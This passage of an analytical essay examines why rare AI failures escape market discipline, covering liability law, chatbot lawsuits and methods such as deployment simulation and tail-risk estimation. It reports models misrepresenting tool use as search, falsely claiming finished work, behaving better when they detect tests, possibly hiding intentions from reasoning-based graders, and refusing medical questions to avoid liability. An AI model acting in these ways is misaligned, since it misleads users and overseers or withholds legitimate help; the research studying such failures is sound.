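The 10% chance of losing 32 points is the most like an AI failure, because the loss is rarely seen and does serious damage. Twice as many students accepted that risk after sampling it as after reading about it. The difference went in the direction Hertwig and colleagues predicted in all six pairs, and was statistically significant in all but the second.

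Small samples explain much of this. The median student pressed the buttons only 15 times before choosing, and on average 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. When the rare outcome was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the gamble 92% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had seen it at least as often as expected.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argue that people who seem to neglect rare events simply haven't seen them. They tested this using prospect theory, which holds that people give small probabilities more weight than they deserve. In the original data, the theory predicted only 27% of the sampling group's choices given the true probabilities, but 69% given the frequencies each student had actually seen. For students who had read the odds, it predicted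 63%. In a new experiment with 46 students, people's estimates of the probabilities closely matched what they had seen. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error doesn't explain the whole effect.

This dispute makes little difference for a single subscriber. Hardly anyone in the running example sees a failure in a given year, so sampling error alone would lead most people to ignore the risk. The dispute matters more for how to correct that mistake. If Fox and Hadar are right, people who read about a rare danger give it too much weight, so publishing a failure rate could make buyers more demanding than the expected harm justifies. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that something similar explains why parents and doctors view vaccine risks differently. Parents read that about 1 in 14,000 children has a seizure after a common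 vaccine, while few doctors have ever seen one.

These experiments are good evidence that experience misleads people about rare events, but their conditions were very different from those of AI failures. Their rarest outcome had a probability of 2.5%, which is 25,000 times one in a million, and the largest loss was 64 cents. They don't show how buyers would react to a published failure rate of one in a million, and they don't apply to a company that counts failures in its own records.

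### Harm to people who never bought anything

Buyers have little reason to pay to prevent harm that falls on other people, such as the clinic's patient. If buyers suffer half of the total harm and perceive a tenth of that half, α is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, unless fines or other costs add to it. If they suffer only a quarter of the total, α is 0.025, which in the running example is low enough for the developer to spend nothing on care.

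Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure that may leave AI companies with too little reason to reduce harm. They say companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential AI harms fall on third parties. This is well-established economics, but it is not evidence about how AI developers behave. For the effect of diffuse and delayed harm, they cite a textbook on environmental policy, a review of tobacco regulation and a paper on short-termism in the financial crisis. Their AI example is people making sexual images of others without consent. It shows clearly how a buyer can ignore harm to a victim. However, the buyer in that case wanted the harmful output, so the example is weak evidence about accidents that neither buyer nor seller wanted.

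Expert opinion also supports this view. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but thought developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies, had the most responsibility for addressing those risks. The paper concludes that this mismatch leads to misaligned incentives. It could, but aircraft makers have strong reasons to prevent crashes even though passengers are more vulnerable. A developer's incentive depends on how much of the harm to users and the public it bears, which the survey did not measure.

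Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a more detailed mechanism. In their theory, AI agents make work cheap, but checking it still takes scarce human time. A business therefore uses agents for tasks that it can't afford to check. It bets that its own losses from failures will be smaller than the cost of checking, and leaves the rest of the tail risk to other people. They measure the harmful part of this unchecked work as

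X = (1 − τ)(1 − v)L,

where L is the amount of work that agents do, v is the share that people can afford to verify, and τ, between 0 and 1, is how closely the agents follow human intentions. If agents did a million tasks, people could verify 80% of them and τ were 0.99, X would be 2,000 tasks.

However, leaving work unchecked is often sensible. The tail risk in the running example is only one cent per use, so paying somebody 50 cents to check each use would be a waste even for a business that bore all the harm. The market fails only where a check costs less than the total harm it prevents but more than the business's share of that harm. With an α of 0.1 and a check that catches everything, the check would have to cost between a tenth of a cent and one cent per use. Only an automated check is likely to be that cheap, and Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may have the same blind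 spots as the agent it checks.

The paper does not measure τ or v in any real business. Its examples are the 2010 Flash Crash, in which trading algorithms helped drain the US stock market of liquidity within minutes, the 2021 collapse of Zillow's house-buying business, and the failure of the Texas power grid the same year. All three were large and visible, unlike thousands of scattered failures that nobody adds up. Zillow's pricing algorithm also built up risk on the company's own balance sheet. The company had every reason to avoid that loss but missed the danger, so the case is better evidence that businesses overlook hidden risks than that they pass them on to others.

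### Pressure from rivals

A developer that spends money on care its customers can't see also has to compete with developers that don't. In the running example, efficient care costs only $3.60 per user per year, so the difference in cost is small. Delay could be much more expensive. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer that postpones a release to do more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. If it lost 2% of its 100 million users because of the delay, each worth $200 of profit a year, it would lose $400 million a year, which is more than the whole efficient budget for care.

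Competition can also increase care. In Daughety and Reinganum's theory, competition lowers each firm's expected sales, which gives it less reason to invest in safety. But a safer product also takes customers from rivals, and when products are close substitutes this can push firms to invest more than is efficient. The theory assumes that customers can see which product is safer. If they can't, no firm gains customers by taking more care, and only the effect of smaller sales remains. Tsoy's more hopeful result for deployers avoids this problem by assuming that accidents raise a deployer's costs directly, whether or not customers hear of them.

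The evidence that rivalry makes AI developers less careful is thin. Much of the work that Bengio and colleagues cite for it consists of theoretical models of AI races. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated competition between developers or states joint highest of 24 risks for severity, at 3.49 out of 5. They estimated that, if current practices continued, it would have a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, meaning something like a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. But Saeri and colleagues say that these numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

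There is better evidence that making a product more appealing can also worsen it in ways users don't notice. In a 2025 study that Bengio and colleagues describe, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the originals on standard tests. A user could easily prefer the warmer model within a day and never discover that its advice had become worse. These errors are far too common to count as rare failures, and the researchers did not examine what developers do under competitive pressure. But the study shows that a developer could make its product both more attractive and more dangerous without standard tests revealing the added danger.

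Developers have taken voluntary precautions despite competition. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most of these frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, although that of Cohere, a Canadian developer, also covers harm from ordinary use. According to Bengio and colleagues, the frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power. A developer could therefore follow its framework fully without finding out how often its model gives a parent the wrong dose of medicine for a child.

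## The case that law must supply the missing price

Supporters of liability accept that buyers see too little to discipline developers, and they want courts to charge developers for the harm that market prices leave out. A developer that had to compensate everyone its model harmed would have an α of 1, even if no buyer ever noticed a rare failure.

### How liability puts a price on hidden risk

Hylton (2013), in *The Law and Economics of Products Liability*, argues that markets deal well with obvious dangers but badly with products that have obvious benefits and hidden risks. When a product is nearly always safe, buyers don't check it for defects because they don't expect to find any. But if manufacturers must pay for injuries, those whose products have more defects face higher costs and have to charge more.

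Model A from the earlier example fails once in a million uses, and model B once in 100,000. At $10,000 a failure and 3,650 uses a year, full liability would cost A's developer $36.50 per user each year and B's developer $365. If the developers passed this on, B would cost users $328.50 a year more than A. A user who would probably never see a failure from either model could still decide whether B's extra good answer every other day was worth about $1.80.

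This works best under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its defective product does, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. Hylton explains that in a simple model the two rules give companies about the same reason to be careful. But under negligence, a developer that met the standard of care would not pay for the harm from its remaining failures, so the price of its product would not reflect that harm. A court would also have to decide how much care was enough for a system that nobody fully understands.

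Hylton's point about zebras concerns manufacturing defects, where one unit in a batch is faulty. A rare AI failure may look like a manufacturing defect to its victim, but every customer uses the same model, so a court may well treat the failure as a design case. Design cases are the most controversial part of product liability law, partly because courts often have to weigh a product's risks against its usefulness.

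### The damages multiplier

Many victims never collect anything, because they don't realise what harmed them or decide that suing isn't worth the trouble. In *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998), written twelve years before their sceptical article on product liability, Polinsky and Shavell gave a rule for correcting this. If an injurer pays for only one harm in m, the court should set damages at m times the harm, h, in each case that succeeds. The injurer's expected payment for each harm is then

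(1/m) × mh = h.

Of the total award mh, h covers the victim's own loss. The remaining (m − 1)h counts as punitive damages, although its purpose is to make up for the cases that never lead to an award.

Suppose one victim in 100 collects in the running example. With ordinary damages of $10,000, the developer pays $36.5 million for $3.65 billion of harm, so α is 0.01 and the developer spends nothing on care. If the court multiplies damages by 100, each successful victim receives $1 million and α returns to 1. The next table shows the effect of other multipliers.

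| Multiplier | Damages per successful case | α | Spending on care per year | Failures per year | Harm plus care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | 0.01 | Nothing | 365,000 | $3.65 billion |
| 10 | $100,000 | 0.1 | $129 million | 100,000 | $1.13 billion |
| 100 | $1 million | 1 | $360 million | 10,000 | $460 million |
| 1,000 | $10 million | 10 | $590 million | 1,000 | $600 million |

A multiplier ten times too low adds $670 million a year to the total, while one ten times too high adds only $140 million. So a court unsure of m would do better to guess high, at least in this example. But guessing high also raises prices, because care and damages together would cost the developer $6.90 per user instead of $4.60. Some people might then stop using a model that was worth having.

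The multiplier should also be smaller if buyers already punish some failures. If lost sales give the developer an α of 0.1, damages have to supply only the other 0.9, or $900,000 per case.

### Why rare AI failures strain the rule

To choose the right multiplier, a court must know how many failures never reach it, including those whose victims never suspect the chatbot. Court records don't include these failures, so the court needs much the same information that buyers lack.

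Victims who do suspect a chatbot need proof. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request may produce a harmless answer the next time. The developer may also have replaced the model before the case comes to court. Lawyers can't tie a particular output to specific programming, which makes it harder to apply the usual tests of defective design, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). A saved conversation helps a great deal because it shows exactly what the chatbot wrote, but it doesn't show whether those words caused the harm.

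When losses are small, a court would also have to predict how the damages multiplier itself changes the number of people who sue. If a failure costs somebody $200 and a lawsuit costs $5,000, nobody will sue even if they are sure to win. A multiplier of 100 raises the award to $20,000, so many people will sue. But if half the victims sue successfully, the right multiplier is 2, and a court that still uses 100 makes the developer pay 50 times the harm.

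American courts would struggle to apply a large multiplier anyway. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages much above nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If one victim in 100 collects, a total award of ten times that victim's harm gives an α of only 0.1. The court has left room for higher ratios where an injury is hard to detect, as it is in many rare AI failures. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from punishing a company directly for harming people outside the case, which is close to what the multiplier does. State laws also generally reserve punitive damages for malice, recklessness or similar conduct, so a developer that merely spent too little on care might owe none.

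Finally, a company can't pay more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Hay and Spier (2003), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, credit Shavell with formalising it in 1986. A firm worth $5 million that might cause $50 million of harm has only $5 million to lose, so its α is 0.1. The multiplier can create this problem where none existed. If the same firm caused $1 million of harm, it could compensate the victim in full, but it could not pay the $100 million that a multiplier of 100 requires. With one victim in 100 collecting, it would expect to pay at most $50,000 per $1 million of harm.

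The largest developers can pay very large awards, but many deployers can't. Hay and Spier study who should pay when a product's buyer harms somebody else, as when the clinic's agent cancels a patient's scan. They find that if buyers can pay in full, buyers alone should be liable, because buyers will then take care and demand safer products. If buyers can't pay in full and are all alike, the buyer should pay first and the manufacturer should cover the shortfall. Hay and Spier assume, though, that buyers can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety, which a clinic choosing an AI agent probably can't.

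Making manufacturers cover the shortfall can backfire if some buyers are much more dangerous than others. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 buyers, 99 value it at $12.99 and do no harm, while one values it at $310.01 and does $300 of harm but can't be made to pay for it. If the manufacturer has to pay instead, it must charge at least $13 to break even. The 99 harmless buyers then leave, the price rises to $310, and the total gain to society from those 100 people falls from $296.02 to one cent. This result depends on the manufacturer charging everyone the same price. AI developers sell continuing access rather than a finished object, so they may be able to restrict risky uses or charge more for them.

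### Weil's proposal for near misses

The judgment-proof problem is worst for catastrophes. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes a way around it in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil wants courts to award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been far worse. For example, a system running a clinical trial might deceive and coerce people into taking part when it can't recruit enough patients honestly. The damages would reflect the catastrophic risk the developer took by releasing the system, and would not require malice or recklessness. Weil would also hold developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance.

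Suppose a released model has a weakness with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected liability is only $5 million, because it can't pay more than it is worth. If the weakness also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss that does $1 million of harm, punitive damages of $9.5 billion after the near miss would add the missing $95 million to the developer's expected liability.

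That award would be 9,500 times the compensation, so it would need new law or a very different attitude from the Supreme Court. A court would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in a million, the right award would be about $95 million, and experts could easily disagree by that much. If near misses were rarer, with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the award would have to be $95 billion, which the developer couldn't pay.

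Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely, perhaps by suppressing the small, visible symptoms of a problem. Weil's answer is to make damages largest where the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. The principle is right, but applying it requires a good understanding of why the system failed. The proposal also does little about the thousands of scattered failures in the running example, most of which could never have become catastrophes. The ordinary multiplier is the relevant tool for those failures.

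### What lawsuits cost

According to Polinsky and Shavell, victims of product accidents and companies together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that victims receive through the courts. In their reply to critics, they compare the system to a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn. Companies pass their legal costs on to customers, and Hylton likens this to a tax on products.

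These costs are large, but liability would still be well worth them in the running example. With the right multiplier, 100 victims a year would collect $1 million each. Another $100 million of legal costs would bring the total for harm, care and lawyers to about $560 million a year, compared with $3.65 billion if the developer paid nothing and took no care. This result depends on the example's assumptions that developers respond to liability and that care reduces harm.

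The response is harder to find in real industries. Polinsky and Shavell cite studies of private aircraft, motor vehicles and childhood vaccines that found no measurable effect of liability on safety, and they note that Goldberg and Zipursky produced no study showing fewer accidents. Goldberg and Zipursky dispute this reading of the studies. Even if the reading is right, the studies cover industries with strong safety regulation, where Polinsky and Shavell expect lawsuits to add least. Polinsky and Shavell also think the case for liability is stronger when the victims were never customers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill. Hylton, who thinks product liability probably does more good than harm, adds that courts have an advantage over regulators because courts respond to actual injuries, whereas a broken rule may never injure anyone.

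Fear of lawsuits can also drive useful products off the market. Several American vaccine makers stopped producing childhood vaccines in the 1980s as suits multiplied, and Congress responded in 1986 with a fund that compensates injured children without proof of fault. AI developers may be especially likely to withdraw useful services because they give so much away. Suppose a medical answer is worth 20 cents to somebody on a free plan, earns the developer half a cent, and causes an average of one cent of harm through rare errors. Under full liability, the developer loses an average of half a cent per answer. It might then have the model refuse medical questions, even though answering them does far more good than harm.

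### Suits over chatbots

Most of the prominent lawsuits so far concern deaths and mental health crises, where the loss is large enough to justify the expense of suing. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that its software was not a product, so strict product liability could not apply. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let the claim proceed. It treated the app as a product where the alleged defects were in its design (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025, *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*).

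No jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. ABC17 News could not immediately obtain the terms. A settlement raises the defendants' α even if the sum is secret, but other developers then can't learn from it what a similar failure would cost them.

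Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and coached him towards suicide, and they claim strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused the death. The company says the full chat history shows the chatbot directing Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it. Both sides have the transcript, so they mainly dispute causation.

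Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raine case with other suits against OpenAI. Most reports count twelve cases, though the Daily Journal counted thirteen. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases discussed in the motion for coordination were over deaths. The coordinated cases were still pending in October 2026, when lawyers filed four more that they expected to join them. It is uncertain how widely other courts will follow the Florida ruling. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually regarded software as a service, and so may not extend strict liability to language models.

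Other suits involve a wider range of harms. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had designed the schedule she followed to reduce the medication keeping her alive. A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

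State governments may be better placed to act on small, scattered losses, since a state can sue even when no single victim has enough at stake to do so. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, and encouragement of violence and suicide. If the states win, this could also help careful developers, because buyers have more reason to believe safety claims when false ones are expensive.

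Social media companies faced similar claims first and have begun to lose. In March 2026, verdicts in New Mexico and California held prominent companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those verdicts make it more plausible that a jury would hold a chatbot developer liable, but they don't settle what counts as a defect in a language model.

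Deployers can be liable as well. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The case shows that a low-cost tribunal can make a small loss worth pursuing, though only for a customer who notices the error and kept a record of it. The decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not consider whether the chatbot's developer should pay anything.

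### New statutes and proposals

The European Union has gone furthest in adapting product liability to AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely to be right.

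These rules address the missing cases by helping more victims to collect, instead of multiplying what each one receives. But individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as those caused by bad tax advice, or a company's own losses. The European Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims.

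In the United States, two Senate bills introduced in 2025 would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let victims and governments sue developers over defects. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about how the systems work. Under a narrower California rule in force since January 2026, a defendant can't escape liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

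## Whether developers can see the failures that each buyer misses

A developer handles every customer's requests, so its records could contain thousands of examples of a failure that hardly any buyer has seen. If the developer finds these examples, it can fix the failure before it leads to a scandal or a lawsuit, and it can show buyers how its model compares with others. Even a developer with a high α will have little idea which failures to prevent if it can't find them in its records.

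### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI described a method called Deployment Simulation, which estimates how often a new model will misbehave before the public uses it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues set out the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
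2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Another model grades each reply, using fixed instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders score real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

Real conversations have the advantage of not looking like tests. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 classified as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, traditional tests will make it look safer than it is.

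The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as help with violence, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

The results show that a developer can see much that its customers can't. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, the graders flagged unsafe help with self-harm or suicide in 3.7 replies per 100,000, or about 1 in 27,000. If everyone faced the same risk, a person with 3,650 uses a year would have about a 1 in 8 chance of seeing such a reply, and would learn almost nothing about the rate. OpenAI's sample of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations would contain about 26 of them. At a billion replies a day, the same rate would produce 37,000 such replies daily.

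However, the graders check only for failures that someone has specified. None of the 20 categories covers ordinary medical mistakes. The category for fabricated facts applies only when the model's written reasoning indicates that a statement is untrue, so a model that told a parent the wrong dose with no sign of doubt would pass.

### How accurate the forecasts were

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

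When the rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing test, which uses conversations that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of 13 (54%).

But the simulation did not beat a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. Large changes matter most to developers, but developers don't know before release which categories will have them.

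The simulation's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11, so the simulation predicted a steep fall when the rate tripled.

Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between their simulation and the real ChatGPT. They had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which would reproduce the real rates if the simulation were perfect. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software they have since replaced. This is encouraging, but it needs to be tested on later models.

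GPT-5.4 was also the only model whose forecasts the researchers made without knowing the results. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and a revised set in April, after the release but before they looked at the outcomes. They later corrected a transcription error that had made their method look better.

### Failures below the floor

OpenAI says that in these experiments the method could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day. The model in the running example fails 1,000 times a day, so its failures would be too rare for the method to measure.

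Williams and colleagues give the case of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a random sample of one million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

So the developer would probably see nothing, although at a billion conversations a day the failure would happen 100 times a day. The same calculation for other rates gives:

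| Failure rate | Failures per day at a billion uses a day | Expected number in a sample of one million | Chance that at least one appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 36.5 million | 27 | 0.03 | 2.7% |

The last row shows the rate that a developer with an α of 1 would aim for in the earlier calculation. The developer could not tell from a sample of a million whether it had reached that rate.

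New kinds of failure are even harder to find. The researchers assume that their audit will notice a new kind once it appears ten times in the sample. On that assumption, 700,000 conversations are enough to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000. At a billion replies a day, that rate would produce nearly 29,000 cases daily. The evidence that the audit works is one retrospective success, in which it found calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations.

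A bigger sample would lower the floor. By the rule of three, 30 million conversations would give a 95% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. If producing and grading each reply costs 10 cents (an invented figure), the sample would cost $3 million, less than 1% of the $360 million that the developer with an α of 1 would spend on care. So the floor seems to depend more on how much the developer chooses to spend than on technical limits. A developer with a very low α has little reason to spend even $3 million, and may prefer not to look, because a record of known failures would help anyone who sued it.

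The graders would also have to be very accurate. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, then in 30 million replies it would flag 3,000 harmless ones along with about three real failures. People could read all the flagged replies, but if nobody did, the measured failure rate would be about 1,000 times too high. Missed failures are a worse problem, because nobody rereads the replies that a grader passes. The graders for dishonesty also rely on the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may write reasoning that is harder to follow or learn to hide their intentions.

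### Traffic outside the sample

The ChatGPT experiments left out a lot of OpenAI's traffic. They excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies' software calls the models), the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI's own employees. They also excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

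The bank's chatbot and the clinic's agent would use the API, so this study would provide no evidence about either. A company that calls a model 100 million times a year could know more about the failures in its own use than OpenAI learned from these experiments. People may also choose a Temporary Chat for the private health questions where a mistake does most harm, though the study has no data on that.

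Even complete logs seldom show what happened after a conversation ended, so a developer can count failures more easily than it can estimate the harm they do.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on the world. A developer can't safely run an untested model on real files to find out whether it deletes them. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's staff, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the software tools' responses. At first, a model acting as judge mistook the imitation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it had stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. This is promising for coding, where a developer can restore the old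 files, but a clinic's appointment system may be much harder to reconstruct.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous requests

A developer can also estimate the risk of a failure that has not yet appeared. Jones and colleagues measure the probability that each test request will produce the bad behaviour, which they call the request's elicitation probability, and extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities.

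The method converts each elicitation probability, p, into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as the worst flood in a century, suggests a pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, then log S(ψ) is roughly a straight line, aψ + b, where a is negative. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in their test. The score that only one request in n exceeds is then

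Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

which corresponds to an elicitation probability of exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Suppose that one test request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, it falls by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in requests. The worst of 10,000 requests would have a probability of roughly 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 roughly 1 in 60. The developer would have good reason to expect failures after release, even though its test of 1,000 requests probably showed none.

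Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using requests designed to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a test of 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the single worst request were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been much larger. The method underestimated the worst risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

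The forecasts never went beyond a thousandfold increase in requests. With a test of 1,000 requests, a developer could forecast failures across a million, but forecasting for a model used a billion times a day would require a millionfold increase. The researchers also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask, and some search for weaknesses. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because measuring every possible harmful answer would have taken far more computation.

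In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure the full probability with less computation. They first show that a single answer per request can mislead. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when they answered each request once. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

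Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed to estimate how often a model gives harmful ones. It alters the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become much more common, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original's probability of a harmful answer is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The technique needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than brute force, and about 500 were enough to measure a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

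The chance of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. When asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated 1 in 200 billion chance of giving a harmful answer. An innocent-looking rewording raised the estimate to about 1 in 670. A developer that tests only one wording could therefore misjudge the risk by a factor of hundreds of millions. Testing many wordings helps. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests gave a reliable forecast of the worst risk among the other 70%.

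Angell and colleagues' method requires access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an altered model. It shifts computing power towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare failure.

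### Probabilities too small to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of failures so rare that nobody can find an example. To simplify its argument, suppose a failure happens only when four independent conditions hold at once, and each holds 1% of the time. The probability of failure is then 1 in 100 million. A developer could estimate how often each condition holds from a few thousand uses and multiply the results, without seeing a failure.

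ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes first experiments in estimating how likely a model is to produce a rare output. The researchers chose outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and gave each method about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling would almost always have produced none of these outputs. The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the output more likely and then corrects the estimate to account for that search.

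Another method can produce an estimate even when a search for bad inputs fails. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. With 65,000 records, this gives more than four billion combinations, enough to include some very rare ones. Its assumption that the two parts are independent can distort the estimate.

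Predicting bad medical advice would be much harder than this. The models had at most four layers, and the "failure" was a single word fragment that a simple filter could have blocked.

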